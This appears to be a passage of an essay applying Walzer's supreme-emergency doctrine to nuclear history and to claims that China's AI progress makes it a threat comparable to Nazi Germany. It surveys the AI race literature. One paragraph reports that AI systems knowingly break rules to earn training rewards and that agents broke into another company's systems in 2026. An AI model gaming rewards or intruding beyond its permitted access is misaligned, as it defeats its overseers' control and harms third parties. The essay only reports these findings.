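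Their fear was reasonable when the work began, but Germany soon stopped trying to build a bomb. The documentary collection German History in Documents and Images records that in June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build one with the resources they had. The regime then dropped the idea, though German physicists kept studying reactors on a small scale, without the factories that a bomb would have required.

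The same month, the American physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans expected to have any. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that the Germans were as able as his colleagues and had started earlier. The Americans moved from research to production about the time the Germans decided against doing so.

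The Germans were just as badly informed. In August 1945 British officers secretly recorded ten captured German physicists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, trying to recall any signs of an Allied bomb. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) points out that Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker could remember only scraps of information from 1940, before the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had really begun. Each side had to guess what the other was doing, and only the Americans thought they were in a race.

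Evidence that the Germans had no serious atomic bomb programme reached the Americans gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, partly because it could so easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not convinced, and wrote in January 1944 that the Americans could not accept the British view as final as long as definite possibilities remained. By June, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was telling members of Congress that the country *had been* in a serious race with Germany.

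Groves had also sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. The team reached Strasbourg in November 1944. According to HistoryNet, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers there and learned more from them than he would from the German scientists in custody. The Nuclear Museum reports that he concluded the Germans did not have a bomb and would probably not be able to make one soon.

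Walzer says that this discovery ended the scientists' supreme emergency, but the records suggest a less definite date. A German bomb had stopped being a realistic danger in 1942, the British thought so by late 1943, and Groves was not convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and their staff. Walzer judges leaders by what they could find out, so 1942 is too early. But he also requires them to search for other options and to keep their fear from becoming self-serving, and by 1944 Groves was treating any remaining doubt as a reason to continue. On his reasoning, a Nazi bomb was so terrible a prospect that almost no evidence could have justified stopping.

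Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. In *Rotblat Account* he reasons that if the Americans were taking so long with all their resources, the Germans could not have been close to finishing first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on its own bomb, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

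Rotblat also recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves's remark betrayed an ally.

Rotblat later asked why so few others left the project. The most common reason his colleagues gave was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He adds that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Rotblat had left the project himself and was writing forty years later, so his account may be hard on those who stayed. But it fits the fact that the project continued after losing its original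 purpose.

The recordings from Farm Hall confirm how little the Germans had done. According to the British report in the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the news of Hiroshima "completely staggered" the prisoners, who at first took it for a bluff to make Japan surrender. In the *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*, the prisoner Horst Korsching says that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany. Bernstein and Cassidy wrote in *Physics Today* in 1995 that the prisoners had believed themselves far ahead. The prisoners then came up with the story that they had deliberately not built a bomb, to keep Hitler from winning. That story is not reliable evidence of German restraint.

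### Hiroshima and the "more ordinary" enemy

By the time the bomb was ready, Germany had surrendered, and the United States used it against Japan. Walzer says the Japanese "had never posed such a threat to peace and freedom as the Nazis had." He considers two defences of the decision, one about what the Japanese deserved and the other about how many lives the bomb would save.

President Truman told Americans that he had used the atomic bomb against the people who attacked Pearl Harbor and who starved, beat and executed American prisoners. Walzer asks how the people of Hiroshima had lost their rights. They may have paid taxes for the ships, sent sons to the navy, or celebrated the news of Pearl Harbor. If that made them legitimate targets, so were the people of Denver or San Francisco. Truman also asked Stimson which Japanese cities were devoted exclusively to war production. This impresses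 Walzer no more, since no American city was either.

The argument that the atomic bombs saved lives is much stronger, and Walzer tries to state it at full strength. Japan had lost the war, but its leaders would not surrender unconditionally, and they had more than two million soldiers ready to defend the home islands. They hoped to inflict so many casualties during an invasion that the Americans would negotiate. Truman's advisers thought the fighting could last until late 1946 and cause up to a million more American casualties. The Americans had already suffered nearly 80,000 on Okinawa, where almost the whole Japanese garrison of 120,000 had died. American bombers were also burning Japanese cities, and a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed an estimated 100,000 people. Dropping two atomic bombs might therefore seem merciful compared with continuing the war.

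Walzer answers that this argument differs in form from the one he accepts for 1940. Britain could say that if it did not bomb cities, the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents. The United States was saying that if it did not use the atomic bomb, it would itself go on burning cities and then invade. The United States was threatening the very disaster it wanted to avert, and it was doing so because it demanded unconditional surrender.

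Walzer thinks the Allies were justified in refusing any settlement with Hitler, but he judges Japan differently. Its rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion", so the Allies had to defeat them but not overthrow them. In his view, the United States owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation, and using the atomic bomb without one was "a double crime".

The political scientist David Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism* (1997), finds this too hasty. He agrees with Walzer that it is fantastic and godlike to weigh one mass of civilian deaths against another, but he thinks that refusing to consider what would happen without the bomb would have been just as horrendous. He finds it hard to deny that at least the first bomb saved many more lives than it took.

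He may be right about the numbers, although any count depends on what would have happened otherwise, which depended partly on the terms Washington was willing to offer. His objection is about whether leaders may calculate at all, so someone could accept it and still agree with Walzer that Japan was a lesser threat than Nazi Germany.

The word "ordinary" is harder to defend from China's standpoint. After Japanese soldiers took Nanjing in December 1937, they spent weeks murdering prisoners and civilians and raping women. Estimates of the dead range from tens of thousands to more than 300,000, and the postwar tribunal in Tokyo put the number above 200,000. A Japanese army unit in Manchuria killed thousands of prisoners in medical experiments and developed plague as a weapon, which the army used on Chinese towns. In the north, Japanese troops emptied and burned whole districts in campaigns the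 Chinese called "kill all, burn all, loot all". Estimates of China's war dead usually run to 15 million or more, including many who died of hunger and disease.

Walzer knew some of this. He quotes Compton, who by then was defending the Hiroshima decision, on the millions of Chinese who died during the Japanese invasion. But he uses the quotation only to attack the idea that war is hell and therefore has no rules, and he doesn't return to the Chinese dead when he ranks Japan.

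He could reply that he was comparing aims. Japan wanted land, raw materials and obedient governments across East Asia. It meant to rule the Chinese, and had no equivalent of Generalplan Ost for removing them from China. Subjugating a people with enormous brutality is different from getting rid of them, but it might well count as enslavement. A Chinese leader who said in 1938 that his people faced enslavement would have had better evidence than most leaders who make such claims.

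Walzer's own argument allows that Japan could have been an ultimate threat to China without being one to the United States, because he thinks a danger aimed at Britain alone could have been of the same kind as Nazism. Even if Japan was such a threat, his verdict on Hiroshima still stands, because in August 1945 Japan was close to defeat and could no longer destroy China or anyone else. People in occupied Asia were still dying in large numbers, and an earlier surrender saved some of them, but Walzer does not accept a faster victory as a reason to kill civilians.

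Japan's record also matters for judging rivals today, because a critic who looked only for a Nazi-like ideology would have missed much of the danger Japan posed. Its leaders had no published plan like Hitler's and no theory that required exterminating the Chinese, yet their war killed millions of Chinese people.

### When the rival is not racing

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?*, written with AI in mind, compares the Manhattan Project with the American build-up of long-range missiles from 1957 to 1962. Belfield says that in both cases good and capable people mistakenly believed they were in an existential race with an expansionary totalitarian regime. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the same point about missiles, quoting Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the RAND Corporation, on the experts' conviction that they were once again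 in a desperate race. Satellite photographs later showed that the supposed Soviet lead did not exist. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, far fewer than the Americans had.

"Mistaken" needs qualifying in the case of the bomb. Until 1942 the two countries knew about the same amount, and a leader who ignored the possibility of a Nazi bomb in 1940 would have been reckless, because being second could have been a catastrophe and an unnecessary research programme would have cost only money. The mistake was to keep relying on the 1940 assessment when there was better information. The Bulletin's recommendation seems right to me only if it means that states should collect as much intelligence as they can about a rival's capabilities and intentions, and assess it soberly.

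Nazi Germany met the nature criterion as fully as any state ever has, yet from 1942 there was no German bomb to race against. The Americans could judge from the regime's character how bad it would be to lose such a race, but not whether they were in one. China's form of government likewise cannot establish whether China is racing for advanced AI.

The bomb also remained available after Germany, the reason for building it, was defeated. Scientists who would have used it only to stop Hitler had no say once it existed, and the officials in charge used it on Japan, which Walzer ranks much lower than Nazi Germany. A rival's unique danger may justify building a weapon, but that doesn't prevent officials from later using it against someone else.

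### The Soviet Union and a lasting emergency

After 1945 each superpower tried to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the other's cities in return. Walzer thinks this threat is immoral because he accepts the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey's principle that whatever is wrong to do is also wrong to threaten if the threat is sincere. He adds that handing the decision to a computer would not help, because the people who planned and programmed the response would still be responsible for it.

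But Walzer rejects Ramsey's best-known analogy, in which a government ends reckless driving by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. The babies would suffer terribly even if nobody crashed, whereas people held hostage by nuclear deterrence lead normal lives and mostly forget about the threat. Walzer thinks this is why deterrence has been so easy to live with.

Walzer nonetheless concludes that deterrence may be necessary for the time being. He considers it highly plausible that Stalinism was a great evil, but his argument requires only that surrender would mean losing "values central to our existence as an independent nation-state." A state that keeps the rules in an ordinary war suffers a partial disadvantage and can make up for it in other ways, but a state without nuclear weapons cannot defend itself at all against an enemy willing to use them. Walzer finds it intolerable that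 "advances in technology" should put any nation at the mercy of a great power willing to menace the world.

This passage is the closest he comes to addressing the fear of a rival with advanced AI, and his threshold here is noticeably lower than the one he uses for bombing German cities. The loss of independence is enough, and the enemy's ideology makes little difference. A reader could easily conclude that any powerful state with a decisive strategic advantage creates a supreme emergency.

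However, Walzer permits less at this lower threshold. States may threaten an evil in order to avoid doing it, but they may not carry out the threat. He calls deterrence a bloodless strategy, and he cites the American diplomat George Kennan, who said he would not want to retaliate against cities even after a nuclear attack had killed millions of Americans. Someone could use this argument to defend matching a rival's AI capability, but not to defend attacking the rival's civilians.

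Walzer writes that supreme emergency "has become a permanent condition", which is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the danger be close. A nuclear war could have begun on any day of the Cold War, but an emergency that lasts for decades is no longer an exception. He seems aware of the problem, since he also says supreme emergency is never a stable position, and that states must look for ways out and take risks to find them. Hendrickson thinks the abuse of necessity is built into the doctrine, because states tend to treat any loss of security as a threat to their survival.

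Others argued directly about whether Soviet rule would be as bad as annihilation. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers compared the danger that the bomb could end human life with the danger that totalitarian rule could end any life worth living. He would not rule out risking annihilation to resist totalitarian rule.

In the same year the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook debated the question in *The New Leader*, an American magazine. Russell had once wanted the West to use its atomic monopoly to pressure Stalin, even at the risk of war. By 1958 he held that if the only alternatives were Communist domination and a war that might exterminate humanity, domination was the lesser evil, because tyrannies change and eventually end, while extinction is permanent. Hook replied that survival is not worth having on just any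 terms. He also thought that if the West was known to prefer surrender, it would invite the threats it feared.

Walzer doubts that anyone really preferred a nuclear holocaust to the spread of Soviet power, despite the slogan of the time, "Better dead than Red". He thinks people accepted deterrence because it seemed to avoid both.

Russell's argument, like Primoratz's reason for not counting enslavement as a moral disaster, depends on the tyranny being temporary. Later events support that assumption in the Soviet case. Soviet rule softened after Stalin died in 1953, and the peoples of Eastern Europe recovered their independence between 1989 and 1991. But the Soviet Union fell while it had powerful rivals, so its fall is little evidence of how long a tyranny would last without them.

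### Iraq and the evil that a regime is doing

During the Gulf War of 1991, American officials compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Walzer observes that the allied governments did not act on the comparison, which he calls "propaganda and nothing more". They stopped fighting once they had driven Iraq out of Kuwait and did not march on Baghdad. After calling on Iraqis to rebel, they failed to help those who did. If they had really thought Saddam was another Hitler, they would hardly have left him in power.

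By 2003 the US government was arguing that Saddam's regime was inherently aggressive and murderous, and that its past showed what it would do with weapons of mass destruction. As Walzer notes, France had such weapons too, and nobody saw them as a reason for war. The case against Iraq therefore depended on the character of its government. The Ethical Spectacle's *Just War Against Iraq in 2003?* read President Bush's rhetoric as a claim of supreme emergency, in which Western civilization was supposedly in danger.

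In a talk on *Arguing About War*, Walzer warns that "evil" is the language of wartime propaganda and says that just war theory normally calls an enemy "unjust". He accepts that some aggressors, like the Nazis, may also be evil, but he denies that a regime's character can justify a war by itself. He argues that states must respond to the evil a regime is doing, not to what it did in the past or might be capable of doing. Aggression and massacre are causes for war while they are going on.

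Saddam's worst crime shows how strict this rule is. In 1988 his forces killed tens of thousands of Kurds, some of them with poison gas, and no foreign army intervened. On Walzer's principle, other states had a just cause for war then, but not in 2003, when Saddam was still in power and no comparable massacre was under way.

First Things' *Iraq* argues that the 2003 Iraq war met the classic criteria of just war theory, while conceding that the Bush administration made serious mistakes. Walzer objected to the war partly because of the evidence. Logos' *Michael Walzer's Arguing About War* summarizes his argument from essays he wrote at the time: most countries develop weapons, so a government that wants to strike first has to show that a particular country's weapons are very likely to endanger others.

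In the 2006 preface, Walzer writes that an authoritarian regime capable of mass murder but not engaged in it "is not liable to military attack and political reconstruction." He was not writing about China, but this rule would forbid attacking any rival merely because advanced AI might make it capable of something terrible. The rule is about when a state may go to war, whereas supreme emergency is about what it may do to civilians once it is fighting. But if a regime's capacity for evil does not justify starting an ordinary war against its army, it can hardly justify deliberately killing the people it governs.

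Walzer thinks other states can do more than wait. Between 1991 and 2003 they contained Iraq with an arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. Embargoes and no-fly zones are acts of war in international law, but Walzer thinks it is common sense to distinguish them from a full-scale war. These measures prevented a weapons programme and further massacres, and the northern no-fly zone also allowed the Kurds to govern themselves.

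Walzer would permit such "force-short-of-war" against a brutal regime that has been aggressive or murderous before and gives reason to think it may be so again. He requires that the measures spare civilians as far as possible and that no blockade deprive them of food and medicine. He also says many states should carry out the measures together, because a country that bears the burden alone will be tempted to replace containment with war. This is part of his explanation for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

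Containment was possible partly because Iraq was weak. The United States and its allies could fly over the country at will, and Iraq could do little in return. No coalition could treat a nuclear-armed great power that way, so the usable measures against such a rival would probably be trade restrictions, inspections it agreed to, and deterrence. The Iraqi regime also became less dangerous while others waited. Walzer's rule is much harder to follow if waiting lets the rival gain an irreversible lead.

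## The argument that AI makes an authoritarian rival comparable

Several people in the American AI industry think that waiting could let China gain just such a lead. None of them argues from Walzer's doctrine. But their claims, put in order, make a case that an authoritarian state with advanced AI could threaten other countries as gravely as Nazi Germany did:

1. The rival rules its own people by repression.
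2. Advanced AI frees it from depending on human enforcers, so its rule can become total and may never end.
3. A lead in AI gives it power over other states.
4. It would use that power to rule those states or remake them.
5. The result would be as grave as a Nazi victory.

This argument is a reconstruction. Each of the first four steps has defenders, though few defend all four with equal confidence. The defenders mostly leave readers to infer the fifth, which might not follow even if the first four were true.

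### Who asserts which steps

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in American AI companies, made an early version of the argument in a 2023 essay against regulating AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his claim that China views AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". Andreessen added that China meant to spread this use of AI abroad, and he thought the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance. He said little about how AI would produce that dominance.

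Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much fuller version in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could police a country with millions of robots "programmed to be perfectly obedient". Soldiers could no longer stage a coup or be won over by a crowd, so the dictatorship might last forever. He argues that the same AI would also give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, which authoritarians could use for "world conquest".

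Aschenbrenner is more careful about what China would do. He writes that he does not know the CCP's intentions, and he concedes that the party might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. He distrusts it because of its record and because he thinks few rulers could resist using such power.

In a 2024 *Commentary* article republished by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, the historian Arthur Herman argues that before China, the United States had never faced an opponent with both the will and the means to transform the world. He says the Soviets sometimes had the will but never the means. He calls China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in its far west, "the first bitter sip" of what Beijing plans for everyone else. He also claims that all Chinese AI research serves a single goal, global hegemony. Most of his evidence concerns cameras, drones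 and research budgets, which indicate that the government wants to be powerful but don't establish what it wants the power for.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei warns of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that watches everything its subjects do. He thinks autocrats have so far been limited by their need for people willing to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit. He worries particularly about China because it is already an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, but he accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. His fear extends beyond China. According to The Decoder, his central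 demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the case in more measured terms. Anthropic asserts that the CCP represses its people, that AI may replace the human enforcers who have limited such regimes, and that AI will shift the balance of power among nations. It claims much less about what the CCP would do to other nations. It expects authoritarian governments to set the rules and norms for AI, and China to sell tools of repression to other autocrats.

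Anthropic also says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a moment when one side wins for good, and it predicts a continuing contest. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, Chinese data centres are common in poorer countries, and Chinese military hackers have got further into the infrastructure of most of the world. The scenario includes no conquest or extermination. It would be less severe than even the surrender of independence, which is on Walzer's list of what a defeat might bring.

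| Step | Andreessen | Aschenbrenner | Herman | Amodei | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival rules by repression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI replaces human enforcers | Not stated | Yes, perhaps forever | Describes AI that assists and supervises officials | Yes | Yes, as a possibility |
| A lead gives power over other states | Yes, with little explanation | Yes, decisively | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no final victory |
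| It would rule or remake them | Would spread its use of AI | Fears so, but does not know | Yes | Fears a global dictatorship | Would shape norms and export repression |
| As grave as a Nazi victory | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Herman comes closest to a Nazi comparison when he discusses biotechnology. He suggests that AI may let China's military and intelligence services build genetic profiles of whole nations and races, a kind of profiling "that a Himmler or a Mengele might have only dreamed about". He thinks this might make it possible to build weapons that harm one race. Aschenbrenner also raises the possibility of a disease aimed at particular ethnic groups. Herman cites a 2005 American assessment that China had an offensive biological weapons programme, a 2015 Chinese book about weaponized viruses, and remarks by some senior officers. Even if all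 of this is accurate, it is evidence only that someone might build such a weapon. The Nazis had marked out whole peoples for death or servitude before they had the means to kill them, and Herman does not show that the CCP has marked out any people in this way.

Most explicit comparisons of the CCP with the Nazis have not been about AI. In July 2020 Marie van der Zyl, the president of the Board of Deputies of British Jews, wrote to the Chinese ambassador in London about the similarities between reports from Xinjiang and Nazi Germany. Her subject was a government's treatment of people already under its control. A year earlier the Australian politician Andrew Hastie had focused mainly on those who failed to prepare, comparing his country's complacency about China to French faith in the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that failed in 1940.

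The argument has a gap between its first and fourth steps. "Authoritarian" describes how a state governs at home, and many authoritarian states have never threatened anyone beyond their borders. A government's cruelty to its own people is some evidence of how it would treat others if it ruled them, but much weaker evidence that it wants to rule them. Proponents therefore need separate evidence about China's foreign aims.

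### Repression without human enforcers

Repression has always needed a lot of people. When East Germany collapsed, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informers in a country of some 16 million. Enforcers can hesitate or refuse. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, around 70,000 demonstrators marched past armed security forces whose commanders let them through, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Anthropic and Amodei have cases like this in mind when they say that human enforcers limit authoritarian rule.

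A regime's need for people to carry out its orders does little to limit its cruelty. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in the Polish town of Józefów offered to excuse any man who did not feel able to shoot the town's Jews. About a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward. The Nazis never ran short of killers, so robots would not have removed a major obstacle to their crimes. Automated repression, in which AI does the work of police, informers and soldiers, would have more effect on how long a regime could last. Russell and Primoratz both relied on the hope that tyrannies end, and AI might make that hope unrealistic.

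The best evidence so far about AI and repression comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared nearly three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. They found that after unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

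Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists got round this by using weather that makes people more likely to protest, since the weather does not depend on what the police have bought. Such weather was followed by less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it was elsewhere. They also found that companies that won police contracts went on to develop more software, for commercial customers as well as for the state. Repression may therefore help to pay for better AI, which in turn helps with repression.

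This is good evidence that AI helps a government keep order, but the argument depends on a much stronger claim. In the years the economists studied, cameras could identify protesters, but police officers still had to arrest them. Fewer protests also don't mean that people had become loyal, and the same people might have protested in a real crisis, when the police were wavering too. Nobody has yet observed a state that could do without human enforcers, so this step of the argument remains a forecast about more advanced AI.

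Herman reports in an article for the Hudson Institute that China's Supreme Court has connected every working judge's desk to an AI system that recommends decisions and looks for wrong decisions and corruption. A judge who rejects a recommendation has to explain why in writing. This fits the forecast better than street cameras do. The judges are still there, but they have less room to be lenient without anyone noticing. A government might therefore get most of the benefit of robot enforcers by using AI to watch human ones.

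When Aschenbrenner writes "perfectly obedient", he also assumes that someone has solved the hard technical problem of making AI systems obey. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI systems already knowingly break rules when this helps them earn training rewards. They cite, among other evidence, investigations of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A dictator who replaced his police with such systems would depend on the AI and on whoever trained and maintained it, instead of on the loyalty of his officers.

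In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists counted 201 foreign sales of facial-recognition technology by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. They were not especially likely to buy AI from the United States or other advanced technology from China. Yang has said that autocratic governments want to predict what citizens will think and do, and that AI is "fundamentally a technology for prediction".

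The economists also found that these purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This is hard to interpret, because a government that is losing control may buy cameras and weaken its courts in the same year without either causing the other.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic overstates the importance of such exports. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he says he shares the concern about surveillance but finds it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression spreading around the world. He cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear to the old American hope that the internet would bring democracy everywhere. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and they doubt that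 Chinese technology will increase repression in countries that have not already chosen it.

The export figures mostly support Ding, since many of the buyers were autocracies before they bought anything. Weak democracies are a harder case for him. If a wavering government can cheaply acquire the means to break up protests, it may never have to choose authoritarianism openly. In either case, a local ruler is using Chinese products on his own people, which is a bad outcome but different from Chinese rule.

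### From a lead in AI to power over other states

The most a lead in AI might give a state is a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that it would do so the "dominance doctrine" and explains how the doctrine's supporters expect it to happen. They expect AI to eventually do most of the work of AI research and produce still better AI, so that the leader's margin grows and nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to invent new weapons and build them in enormous numbers. Finally, it can easily disable any opponent, shut down every other AI programme, and keep its position permanently.

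Aschenbrenner illustrates the military part of the argument with the Gulf War of 1991. He credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would be worth about as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. A lead of three months would be worth less than three years of ordinary progress, which is not usually enough to decide a war. But Aschenbrenner argues that in a very rapid takeoff, even a few months might separate human-level AI from something far beyond it.

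Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but the United States, Russia and China all have them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear arsenals too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles in advance, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that nuclear states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

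Rendall and colleagues do not think anyone can settle this in advance. They compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a reason not to dismiss the danger, but a poor basis for the well-informed decision that Walzer demands of a leader. Anyone who says that nobody can foresee what superintelligence will do cannot also be confident that it would let China conquer the world.

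Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any state will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They suggest that dominance may depend more on the size of a state's lead than on crossing some threshold before its rivals, which is what supporters of racing seem to have in mind. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29, so a small lead would not bring dominance however advanced the technology became.

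They also give reasons to expect gaps to stay small. Catching up tends to be cheaper than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. A follower can also steal from the leader. AI companies generally reach the second or third level on a common five-level security scale, where the top level would keep out the most capable state hackers. A state that thought it was about to lose everything could sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI might improve defences against hacking, and a sudden acceleration could open a large gap before anyone reacted. But they think that the faster AI advances, the more likely its owners are to lose control of it, in which case no government has the advantage.

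Aschenbrenner also relies on theft, but as the way for China to win. He argues that China could steal the key algorithms or an entire trained model, build more power stations and data centres than the United States, and take fewer precautions. He notes that over about a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Theft would certainly help China catch up, but it is less clear how it would help China stay ahead, since the United States also has capable spies and could steal from China in the same way.

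Ding objects that a country can have excellent AI and still take a long time to become more powerful because of it. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with broad uses and found that each took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and supply. He adds that China has been slow to adopt new technology widely. It has very strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

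Ding considers whether AI will speed up its own adoption this time. He offers as a counterexample an OpenAI project in which three engineers had AI write an entire software product. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor-quality code, and the engineers had to reorganize their work around supervising the AI. He reasons that if three people had to make such adjustments, an army will need far more time. A ChinAI reader who admires Ding's book commented that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI improving enormously in a short time.

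The reader has a point, because the difficulties of three engineers using one generation of AI are limited evidence about much better systems, which might do the reorganizing themselves. Ding's history also applies better to some uses of AI than to others. Re-equipping an army takes years, but an intelligence agency could use a new hacking tool on the day it arrived. Anthropic cites its Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack, and says the CCP would have had first access if a Chinese company had built it. Ding accepts that there is "some validity" to this, because Chinese regulations might require companies to report such flaws to the government, but he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Better hacking would give China real power over other countries, but dominating them would take much more.

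For now the United States is ahead. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of China's, though it called such estimates necessarily uncertain. It thinks tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. The gap in computing power is much larger. According to one forecast that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and is asking for policies that would hold them back, so it has a stake in these estimates. But a lead of "several months" is not an alarming figure, since it implies that China would have to overtake the United States before it could dominate anyone.

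Anthropic's two complaints about Chinese companies also do not easily support the larger fear. It says these companies have stayed close to American ones by getting around chip controls, through smuggling and renting banned chips in other countries, and by distilling American models. If so, much of China's progress depends on having American frontier models to copy. A company that learns mainly from a competitor's models can get very close to them, but will find it hard to go far beyond them that way.

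### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China would be much less likely to gain a decisive advantage if it were not trying to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, doubts that it is. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He still thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader extend its advantage indefinitely, and he fears that a false story about China will bring on the race it describes.

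Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, lays out the evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its urgent aims are to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would require. Its main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thinks Chinese leaders have long viewed AI in this practical way.

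Funding levels are consistent with this. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised a total of about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They also note that Washington has at times loosened its own controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be strange during an existential race.

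Some Americans who say that China is racing have had something to gain. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Such claims could still be true, and Transformer accepts that some people who promote the story sincerely believe it.

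There is also evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made it the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues note an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has spent on AI and chips, and says that Chinese strategists count on AI to catch up with and then surpass the American military. Low spending may partly reflect a shortage of chips and capital, in which case it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would do with more of either. China could also have a secret programme that does not appear in its public plans.

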